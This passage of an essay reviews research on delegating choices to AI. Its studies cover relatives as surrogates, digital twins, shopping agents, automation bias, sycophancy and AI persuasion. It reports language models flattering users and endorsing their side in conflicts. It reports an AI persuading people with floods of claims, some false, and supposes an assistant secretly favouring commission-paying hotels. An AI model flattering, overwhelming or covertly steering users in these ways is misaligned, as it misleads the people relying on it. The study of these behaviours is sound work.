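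Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks may not behave like the agents in their theorems, since a network's preferences may be circular or change with the wording of a question. They argue that their results are still informative, because if universal delegation is this hard with a transparent and rational agent, it can only be harder with an opaque one. That seems plausible for the negative result, but the positive results don't carry over in the same way. Alice can work out that delegating to Bob benefits her because she knows how he will choose in each case. She doesn't know this about an assistant that chooses differently when she rephrases the request.

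The results also idealise you, the person delegating. They assume you have a fixed payoff for every outcome, which excludes options that are on a par in Chang's sense. They assume the agent can't change what you like, although recommender systems may do so. They also assume you get no value from choosing itself, so someone who loves poring over a menu would have to add that pleasure to the calculation.

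Most of these models describe a single decision to delegate. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version in which Alice learns from repeated attempts, but in the box example she already knows the odds that Bob is on commission. A traveller who has just installed an assistant doesn't know whether the chance that it is on commission is 5 per cent or 95, and whether to delegate could depend on which it is.

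## Tests of how well people and AI systems choose for others

A new user can't tell how often an assistant will choose as they would, but researchers can measure this. They have asked relatives, friends and several kinds of software to choose for a person, or to predict what that person would choose, and counted how often the answers matched what the person said they wanted. The resulting percentages are easy to misread, because a stranger who always picks what most people pick will also match a person's choices fairly often.

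### Relatives who decide for patients

When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a surrogate, such as a husband or daughter, to make the decision the patient would have made. This standard, known as substituted judgment, is close to the one Shemmer defends for Deedee and her package.

Shalowitz and colleagues (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates predict which treatments patients would want. The studies used hypothetical scenarios because researchers can't find out what unconscious patients want, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. In one scenario, the patient has spent a few months in a coma after a major stroke and can't breathe without a machine. Patients said which treatments they would want, and surrogates separately predicted their answers.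 Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them as surrogate, or when the two had already discussed treatment.

Some studies have found that surrogates predict patients' choices more accurately after discussing treatment with them. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, includes a study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss their values predicted better than those who hadn't. Even so, median agreement was only 71 per cent among the studies in the review that reported percentages.

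Talking with the patient may affect a surrogate's confidence more than their accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew*, discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know what the patient wants. The couples in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* also drew on earlier conversations, which made them confident that they were deciding correctly.

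Surrogates in the same investigation believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but they couldn't entirely put their own aside. The investigators think some mistakes may come from different attitudes to risk rather than from misjudging what the partner wants. For example, a wife might know that her husband dreads being disabled and still agree to risky surgery that he would have refused.

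A high rate of agreement can be uninformative when most patients make the same choice. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered whether the patient should get tPA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, or no treatment after a hypothetical stroke. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who said yes for every patient would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time.

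Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than you would get by shuffling the surrogates' answers among the patients. In the tPA scenario, 97.5 per cent of patients and 97.5 per cent of surrogates said yes, so chance alone would produce about 95.1 per cent agreement (0.975² + 0.025²). Kappa is therefore only 0.18. In a scenario about joining a particular kind of clinical trial, patients disagreed with each other much more, and kappa was −0.02. So the surrogates did well when nearly all patients wanted the same thing, and knowing the individual patient matters least in such cases.

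### Following similar people or following the crowd

A relative may know you well without sharing your taste. For choices such as films and hotels, you could instead follow people whose past opinions agree with yours. In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2018) studied when this works better than following everybody.

One method they tested weights each person's opinion by how similar their taste is to yours. Suppose three friends have stayed in the same three hotels as you, and also in two you are now considering. All of you rate hotels from 1 to 5.

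| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | You |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel in Rome | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Hotel in Porto | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Hotel in Ghent | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Correlation with you** | **1** | **0.5** | **0** | |
| New: quiet hotel | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? |
| New: rooftop hotel | 2 | 4 | 5 | ? |

The correlation measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together. It is 1 for Ana because she ranks the three hotels as you do and with the same relative gaps, even though her scores are less extreme. You then predict your own rating of a new hotel with a weighted average:

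predicted rating = Σ (wⱼ × uⱼ) / Σ wⱼ,

where uⱼ is friend j's rating of the hotel and wⱼ is that friend's correlation with you. For the quiet hotel this gives (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 + 0 × 1) / 1.5, or about 4.3. The rooftop hotel gets about 2.7, so you should book the quiet one. If you had simply averaged your friends' ratings, the rooftop hotel would have won by 3.7 to 3.

This method's weakness is that it relies on only three shared hotels. If you had been in a better mood in Porto and given the hotel there a 5, your correlations with Ana, Ben and Cleo would have been 0.87, 0.87 and 0.5. The weighted method would then have narrowly chosen the rooftop hotel.

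Analytis and colleagues measured how much shared experience is enough to predict what someone will like. They took the ratings of 14,000 people who had each scored the same 100 jokes on a website, and divided these people at random into communities of 250. For each person, they used between 5 and 75 jokes to estimate how similar everyone else's taste was. They then predicted which joke the person would find funnier in each of the 300 possible pairs from 25 jokes they had set aside.

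Copying a random member of the community gave the right answer about 54 per cent of the time. When people had rated very few jokes in common, more than four fifths of them did best by averaging the ratings of the whole community, or of everyone in it whose taste seemed at least slightly similar. Weighting ratings by similarity of taste did better than the whole-community average after about 15 jokes. With 75 jokes, the simple averages were best for only about a tenth of people.

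Copying the one person who seemed most similar was almost never the best method, probably because people with different tastes can agree repeatedly by chance. Suppose that only 5 people in a community of 250 share your taste and agree with you about a joke 80 per cent of the time, while the others agree with you half the time. After five jokes, you would expect about 2 of the 5 to have agreed with you every time (5 × 0.8⁵), but also about 8 of the other 245 (245 × 0.5⁵). So a person who has matched you perfectly has only about an 18 per cent chance of sharing your taste. For the acquaintance in the earlier film example, the chance reached 82 per cent after five agreements because it started at 30 per cent, compared with 2 per cent here. Analytis and colleagues found that averaging the opinions of several similar people reduces this problem. The best number to average was about 100 when people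 had little shared experience and about 30 when they had the most.

How well a crowd's average opinion predicts a person's choices also depends on that person's taste. Averaging the whole community's opinions predicted over 70 per cent of choices for people with mainstream tastes, but did worse than a coin toss for people with unusual tastes. Those people gained most from finding a few others with similar tastes, and they could start doing this after fewer jokes when their peers varied widely.

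These numbers come from a simulation in which nobody was actually choosing, and the data were about jokes, on which people agreed very little. Friends also tend to resemble each other, and Analytis and colleagues point out that someone with similar friends might need much more shared experience before weighting their opinions works better than taking a plain average. Still, the result partly supports a new assistant recommending popular hotels, because a guess at your particular taste could easily be worse before the assistant has much information about you.

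### Friends against an algorithm

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The researchers chose jokes because people should have many advantages over a computer in judging humour. *It's No Joke*, a summary of press coverage of the study, reports that they used 33 jokes and recruited 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends. The recommender systems did better than strangers, friends and family, but people were still reluctant to rely on the systems.

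This result is old, but it is useful because the friends and spouses really knew the person. Knowing someone for years evidently doesn't guarantee that you can rank jokes for them. The result doesn't show that a computer would choose jokes better in ordinary life, where a friend also knows which ones you have already heard and whether you are in the mood. Neither matters much when someone ranks a fixed list.

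### Language models that answer as a particular person

A recommender system usually needs other people's ratings of the things it recommends. A language model can instead read about a person and answer a new question as that person might. Researchers call such a simulation a digital twin. If digital twins worked well, an assistant could use yours to predict whether you would mind a 6 a.m. flight without asking you.

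Early results with digital twins were encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies. One built twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, and the other built twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. The twins in the second study matched people's answers to held-out questions about 72 per cent of the time. People don't always give the same answer twice, and the twins' accuracy was about 88 per cent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

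Peng and colleagues then gave those twins a harder test, made up of 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. The same Americans returned and answered the same questions as their twins. The researchers scored each twin's answer as 1 minus its distance from the person's answer, divided by the range of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that did too.

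| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The score of 0.748 is not far above the 0.629 that random numbers get. The detailed twins were hardly more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and not significantly more accurate than one given only facts such as age, income and religion. The extra information improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the differences between people.

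Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve while accuracy barely changes. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, missing each by one point. The detailed twins might answer 3 and 5. These answers put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point.

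The twins' errors came mostly from being too alike. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of the model with no information than to the answers of the people they were imitating. The twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those people's were, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. An assistant that consulted such a twin about sharing your data might therefore share more than you would like. The twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate politics.

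These tests mainly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation they reached with any set-up was 0.232. Better models may raise that figure, but this comparison gives little reason to expect that a newer model will fix the problem.

### The average person and this person

Realistic answers from a group of twins don't show that any twin resembles its owner. Suppose 60 per cent of travellers prefer a hotel by the sea and 40 per cent prefer one in town. A set of twins could reproduce these proportions exactly even if they were shuffled and each traveller had a stranger's twin. On average, the shuffled twins would match their travellers only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A travel agent who sent everybody to the sea would match 60 per cent of them, despite being wrong about the group's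 overall preferences.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in real data from 12 behavioural experiments taken by both the Americans in the earlier dataset and their twins. One experiment tested framing by describing the same options in different words. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028.

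The highest correlation, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the twins' average moved in the wrong direction, so someone who tested only averages would have rejected the twins that predicted individuals best.

I doubt that flaws in the twins fully explain these low correlations. Personality may have very little effect on how far a change of wording shifts someone's answer, and a single answer contains a lot of noise. Wang and colleagues saw part of this problem and added a study of what Democrats and Republicans think of each other, in which a person's party clearly matters. Across both sets of tests, newer models and more information about each person improved some measures, but didn't reliably make the twins a substitute for asking people.

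Everyday writing may also be a poor source of information about a person. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They compared the results with the people's actual scores and with the models' answers when given no posts. Providing posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did providing more of them. The models were most accurate for people with middling scores and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes.

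When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's personality scores, however, it could often answer the questionnaire in a way that fitted them, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. This suggests that GPT-4 was better at acting on a description of someone than at working out what they were like. The four models were old or small, so this needs testing on newer assistants. If it is true of them too, a traveller might do better to write "I hate crowds" than to rely on the assistant to infer this from ten years of messages.

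*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports a more positive result on a narrower task, in which twins predicted how people would rate health messages. The twins correctly identified a rating as positive, neutral or negative between 66 and 75 per cent of the time. People also rated messages picked by models such as GPT-5 and Grok-4 higher on average than randomly picked ones. Picking messages is closer to choosing for someone than filling in a questionnaire is. But beating a random choice doesn't establish that the models identified what *each* person liked, because sending everybody the most popular message would normally do that too.

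For someone who wants to delegate, the most useful test would measure whether the system ranks that person's options correctly. A twin that overestimates how much you would like each of two hotels by one point will still book the right one. Peng and colleagues' accuracy score penalises this harmless error, and their correlation compares you with other people, not one hotel with another. The interview study that preceded theirs reported a much higher correlation, calculated across questions for each person. That measure is closer to what a traveller needs, but a twin could also score well on it just by predicting the answers nearly everyone gives.

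The joke simulation comes closest to a good test. It measured how well each method predicted which of two jokes a person preferred, and one of the methods was to use the whole crowd's average. A developer could test an assistant the same way and report how often it was right on the pairs where the user disagreed with the majority.

### AI agents that shop

Researchers can test an AI shopping agent's choices directly, because it looks at a page of products and puts one in the basket. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy products such as toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines for "a typical person". Between trials, they shuffled the products' positions and randomly changed their prices, ratings and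 numbers of reviews. They also added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. Better products were therefore no more likely than worse ones to get good positions or flattering labels.

The agents almost always followed simple instructions about budget, colour or brand. They did worse when nobody told them what to look for, even if one product was plainly the best. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 per cent of the time. When one was instead rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different one 28.7 per cent of the time. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger. Missing a 1 per cent discount costs the buyer very little, but it is unclear what the agent was responding to instead of the price.

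To find out, Allouah and colleagues estimated how much each feature added to a product's appeal. In their model, the probability that the agent chooses product j from the eight is

P(j) = e^(Uⱼ) / (e^(U₁) + … + e^(U₈)),

where Uⱼ adds up the effects of the product's position, labels, price, rating and reviews, along with a constant for the product itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, for example, the "Sponsored" label adds −0.135. This multiplies the odds of choosing the product by about 0.87, so a product with a 10 per cent chance drops to 8.9 per cent. The table gives the new probability for a product that started at 10 per cent.

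| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

All three models were more likely to choose products with lower prices, better ratings and more reviews, as most shoppers would. But they were also more likely to choose products in the top row, and each chose more often from certain columns, which differed between models. Given eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time, and about five times as often if it were in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move was equivalent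 to a much smaller price cut.

The order here was random, so a product's position was no guide to its quality, though it can be in a real shop that lists its best products first. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured the top when a plain ranked list of data replaced the web page. Telling them to give priority to price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, though position still had some effect. So a buyer can partly correct an agent's priorities, but may not be able to stop it from favouring something just by telling it not to.

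Sellers could also influence the agents' choices. Allouah and colleagues gave another AI model the sales figures and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing features. In three quarters of cases this made no significant difference. On average, though, the rewritten product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent, and one mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 points. The product hadn't changed, so any buyer who would have preferred another mousepad was worse off.

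Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently. In the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top between a preview and the official release, which is a reason to test each new model. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which position affects agents' choices far more than price and quality do. The simulation assumes this, based on earlier studies, so its results aren't evidence that newer agents choose this way.

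Allouah and colleagues didn't compare the agents with human shoppers, who also favour the top of the page. Because the agents were buying for a typical person, the experiment can't show whether their choices would suit a particular person. When choosing fitness watches, Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit 45 per cent of the time, and the other two models picked it about 25 per cent of the time. At most one of these figures can match the share of buyers whom that watch would suit best, and we don't know whether either does.

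### When somebody pays for the recommendation

The sponsored label made the agents less likely to choose a product, which is mildly reassuring. But sellers pay for sponsorship largely to get a better position, and position often mattered more than the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to a product's appeal and the label subtracts only 0.135. A seller who paid to move from the bottom row to the top would nearly triple the odds of a sale, even with the label. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects would almost cancel out.

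In this experiment, sponsorship was a visible label in the shop, and the agents' developers had nothing to gain from it. When a travel assistant's developer earns a commission, the developer might instruct the assistant to prefer certain hotels, or train it on past bookings that earned money. There might then be no label for the traveller to see or the assistant to penalize. So we can't infer from the penalty for sponsored products whether an assistant would resist its own developer's interests.

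Testers could check this by changing only the commission each hotel pays, then use the shopping experiment's method to express the result in money. Suppose payment added 0.3 to a hotel's appeal, and the assistant was as sensitive to price as Claude Sonnet 4 was (a coefficient of about −1.6 on the logarithm of price). The assistant would then treat a paying hotel as equal to an otherwise identical one that cost about 17 per cent less. A traveller could understand that figure much more easily than a promise that recommendations are impartial. If the favouritism came from training, though, changing the payments during the test might have no effect, and testers would have to swap the hotels' names instead.

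An agent can also choose well but do things you never authorised. For example, it might book the right hotel but also sign you up for the chain's loyalty scheme. A test that records only what the agent chose would miss this failure.

### New choices and rare ones

For routine choices, it may be enough for an assistant to match what you have chosen before. If it has filled your weekly grocery basket correctly for a year, it will probably do so next week, and it doesn't matter much whether it understands why you buy oat milk or simply copies your last order.

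Copying someone's choices without knowing the reasons for them stops working when the options change. If you order lamb at eight dinners out of ten, a system that always orders lamb will match you 80 per cent of the time, but it can't help you at a restaurant that doesn't serve lamb. To find this weakness in advance, you would have to test the system on menus unlike the ones it learned from.

People tend to stick with an option already selected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues found that their twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The researchers think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the published experiment. Success on famous tests may therefore overstate how well a system would do on a question that nobody has written about.

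Past choices can also be the wrong thing to match. Kleinberg et al. (2023) describe "inversion problems", in which the real goal depends on a mental state that behavioural data don't measure directly. One of their examples is a smart pantry whose producer wants you to enjoy it in the long term. A pantry that perfectly predicted what you would eat at midnight would get full marks on a test of predictive match, but it might stock food that you wish weren't in the house.

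Rare choices are even harder to test, because they barely affect an overall score. Suppose you make 100 bookings, of which 98 are ordinary and 2 are for unusual occasions, such as a trip with a parent who has just left hospital. An assistant that gets every ordinary booking right and both unusual ones wrong will still match your choices 98 per cent of the time. Even getting both unusual ones right would be only weak evidence that it handles such trips well, since an assistant that was right half the time on them would do this one time in four. Testers could collect similar trips from many travellers, but this would show how well the assistant chooses for travellers in general, and the right choice for your parent might depend on details that no other family shares.

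The studies of surrogates judged their answers against an uncertain standard. Patients who were well enough to answer questions guessed what they would want in a coma, and a daughter who disagreed with her father's guess counted as wrong. Nobody could check whether he would still have agreed with it once he was in a coma.

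## Experiments and usage records on how people rely on AI advice

To delegate decisions well, you need to trust advice more when it is good and less when it is bad. An assistant that chooses as you would nine times in ten could still harm you if you accept its tenth choice as readily as the other nine. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people adjust their trust in machines this way, and records of real conversations with AI assistants now add some evidence from outside the laboratory.

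### Two ways to get reliance wrong

In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer because people can agree with an AI without relying on it. If you already believed that a ferry runs on Sundays and the assistant agrees, researchers can't tell from your final answer whether you trust it. Switching to the assistant's answer after believing the opposite is evidence that you do.

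Suppose three travellers each disagree with an assistant about 100 yes-or-no questions on ferries, and the assistant is right about 85 of them.

| | Maya | Tom | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 15) | 15 (100%) | 5 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| Right advice refused (out of 85) | 0 (0%) | 10 (12%) | 15 (18%) |
| **Final answers that are right** | **85** | **85** | **85** |

All three finish with the same accuracy, but they treat the advice differently. Maya switches to the assistant's answer every time, and would have done so even if it were right only half the time. Priya catches every error but also rejects 15 right answers. To see whether someone's trust depends on the quality of the advice, you can subtract the share of wrong advice they accept from the share of right advice they accept. The result is 0 percentage points for Maya, 55 for Tom and 82 for Priya.

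Following advice about as often as it is right isn't enough either. If a fourth traveller accepts 85 per cent of the assistant's answers, matching its accuracy, but picks them at random, he will end up with only 74.5 right answers on average (0.85 × 85 + 0.15 × 15).

Published results often omit some of the counts needed to judge how people rely on AI advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment in which Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with help, the experts abandoned their own assessment and adopted the AI's. Switching made 29 of these estimates better and 38 worse, so harmful switches were 7 per cent of the estimates made with help and 57 per cent of the switches. Neither percentage shows how often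 the experts accepted wrong advice, because that also depends on how often they rejected it. With so few switches, a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance even if switching helped as often as it hurt.

All these measures require a question with a right answer, and whether a hotel is charming doesn't have one. Most of the experiments use facts, diagnoses or puzzles, so they are better evidence of how people rely on AI advice about ferry times than about matters of taste.

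### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated alert or recommendation despite available evidence against it. In a 1992 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. When an automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire, 75 per cent did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake.

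Psychologists call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system gave no alert, like a traveller who never looks up the visa rules because her assistant didn't mention them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment with 120 final-year medical students who used simulated prescribing software. On simple tasks, wrong advice increased errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes.

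Other experiments found too little reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) showed that people often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms human judgment, and called this algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, and called this algorithm appreciation. The findings are compatible, because people may expect a great deal of an algorithm until they see it fail.

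Longoni and Cian (2022) found that people preferred an AI's recommendations when they wanted something useful, but a person's when they wanted something enjoyable. In the joke study, people were likewise reluctant to use a recommender, even though it predicted their taste better than their friends did. In such cases, people base their trust on assumptions about what machines are good at rather than on the machine's record.

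Even learning about a machine's errors doesn't reliably correct those assumptions. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants heard that an automated aid had made twice as many errors as they had. They trusted it more when the researchers also explained why it might err, apparently because the explanation made its errors seem excusable.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially on decision tasks. A person who always knew when to follow the AI would do at least as well as the better of the two, so the result suggests that people often follow it at the wrong times. However, the experiments used many kinds of AI, and most of them predate today's assistants.

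### Wrong answers from language models

People can also follow wrong advice on problems they could solve themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a coffee and a biscuit cost €4.40 together, and the coffee costs €4 more than the biscuit. Most people first think that the biscuit costs 40 cents, but it costs 20.

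Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate reasoning. According to Kyle Orland's Ars Technica report, *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, participants accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled it 19.7 per cent of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* puts the acceptance of wrong answers at 80 per cent, perhaps because that figure covers only some of the trials.

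Accepting an AI's answer to a puzzle without checking it can be reasonable if the AI is usually right and a mistake has no consequences. But Shaw and Nave also varied time pressure and incentives, and faulty AI answers lowered accuracy in every condition. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its answers unchecked, as were people who scored lower on fluid intelligence or on enjoyment of thinking.

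Shaw and Nave's experiments show that most people don't check an answer even when they have the means to. The experiments are too narrow to establish the pair's broader view, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI is a third system of thought, as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation.

Labelling advice as coming from an AI can be enough to make people rely on it more. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a game, run by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, in which players saw a partner's past choices and judged whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Many players acted on the AI label even though the partner's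 record was better evidence.

Some of this trust may come from a general attitude to technology. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people and found that those who trusted automated systems in general were more willing to defer to AI about matters such as job interviews and criminal judgments. But trusting automated systems in general gives someone no particular reason to trust a specific one, such as the system booking her hotel. They measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and recruited their sample through computer science students in Milan.

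The way a language model writes also affects how far people rely on it. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with a model less and answer more accurately. Earlier work on automation, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis, and more when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. An assistant that returns one finished itinerary and describes every hotel in the same assured tone has both features.

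### Advice that agrees with you

How an assistant responds to a user's plans is poor evidence of whether it understands her if it approves of almost everything. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. Reddit isn't an authority on ethics, but a poster who wanted an outside opinion from the models would often have received only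 approval.

In three further experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The researchers had set up the AI to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

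| | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or a machine-like style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply supposedly from a person or an AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +25% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got sycophantic replies with people who got non-sycophantic ones. The effect was smaller in the live conversation, probably because people had firmer views about their own lives than about a story they had just read. Neither a machine-like style nor knowing that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective, plausibly because praise counts for more when it seems to come from a neutral party. A user who trusts an AI because it has no feelings may therefore be especially susceptible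 to sycophancy.

The participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the experiments, quality ratings were 9 per cent higher in both. The preferred replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's point of view. The participants therefore trusted the model more when its advice was worse, at least by the community's standard.

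"Dependence" in the title means that, after one exchange, people said they were willing to return. The experiments didn't follow them to see whether they came back or apologised. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may flatter less. But users prefer agreement, which gives developers a reason to keep some flattery in any model.

This also applies outside quarrels. Suppose a traveller tells an assistant that she wants to visit five cities in six days with her elderly father. A friend would ask about her father. A sycophantic assistant would praise the plan and book the trains, and she would feel that it had understood exactly what she wanted.

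### Being persuaded by an AI

An adviser can also change your mind, and you might take the change as a sign that its reasons were good. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested how persuasive AI systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

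The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, but the AI still moved ratings 4.1 points more than they did.

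The AI lost this advantage and did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to replies of similar length and speed to theirs. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims persuaded people more.

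The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants whether they had felt understood. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages lowered this rating by 6.8 points out of 100. Longer replies may respond to more of what a person wrote, but people can also feel understood because they received a lot of text faster than another person could produce it.

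In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI competed against professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading is less reassuring when someone delegates a choice, because even brief persuasion can lead a traveller to pay for a non-refundable room.

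The experiments are a limited guide to ordinary advice. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas a travel assistant might not have that aim. The human persuaders were strangers, and a friend might do better. The AI's advantage was also smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, though it fell only from 7.0 points to 5.4.

Still, they show why feeling convinced or understood is weak evidence of a good recommendation. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that an assistant understands what you want. Suppose also that you would feel understood 90 per cent of the time if it does, and 80 per cent of the time if it doesn't but writes long, friendly replies. Feeling understood should then raise your estimate to only about 53 per cent (0.9 / 1.7).

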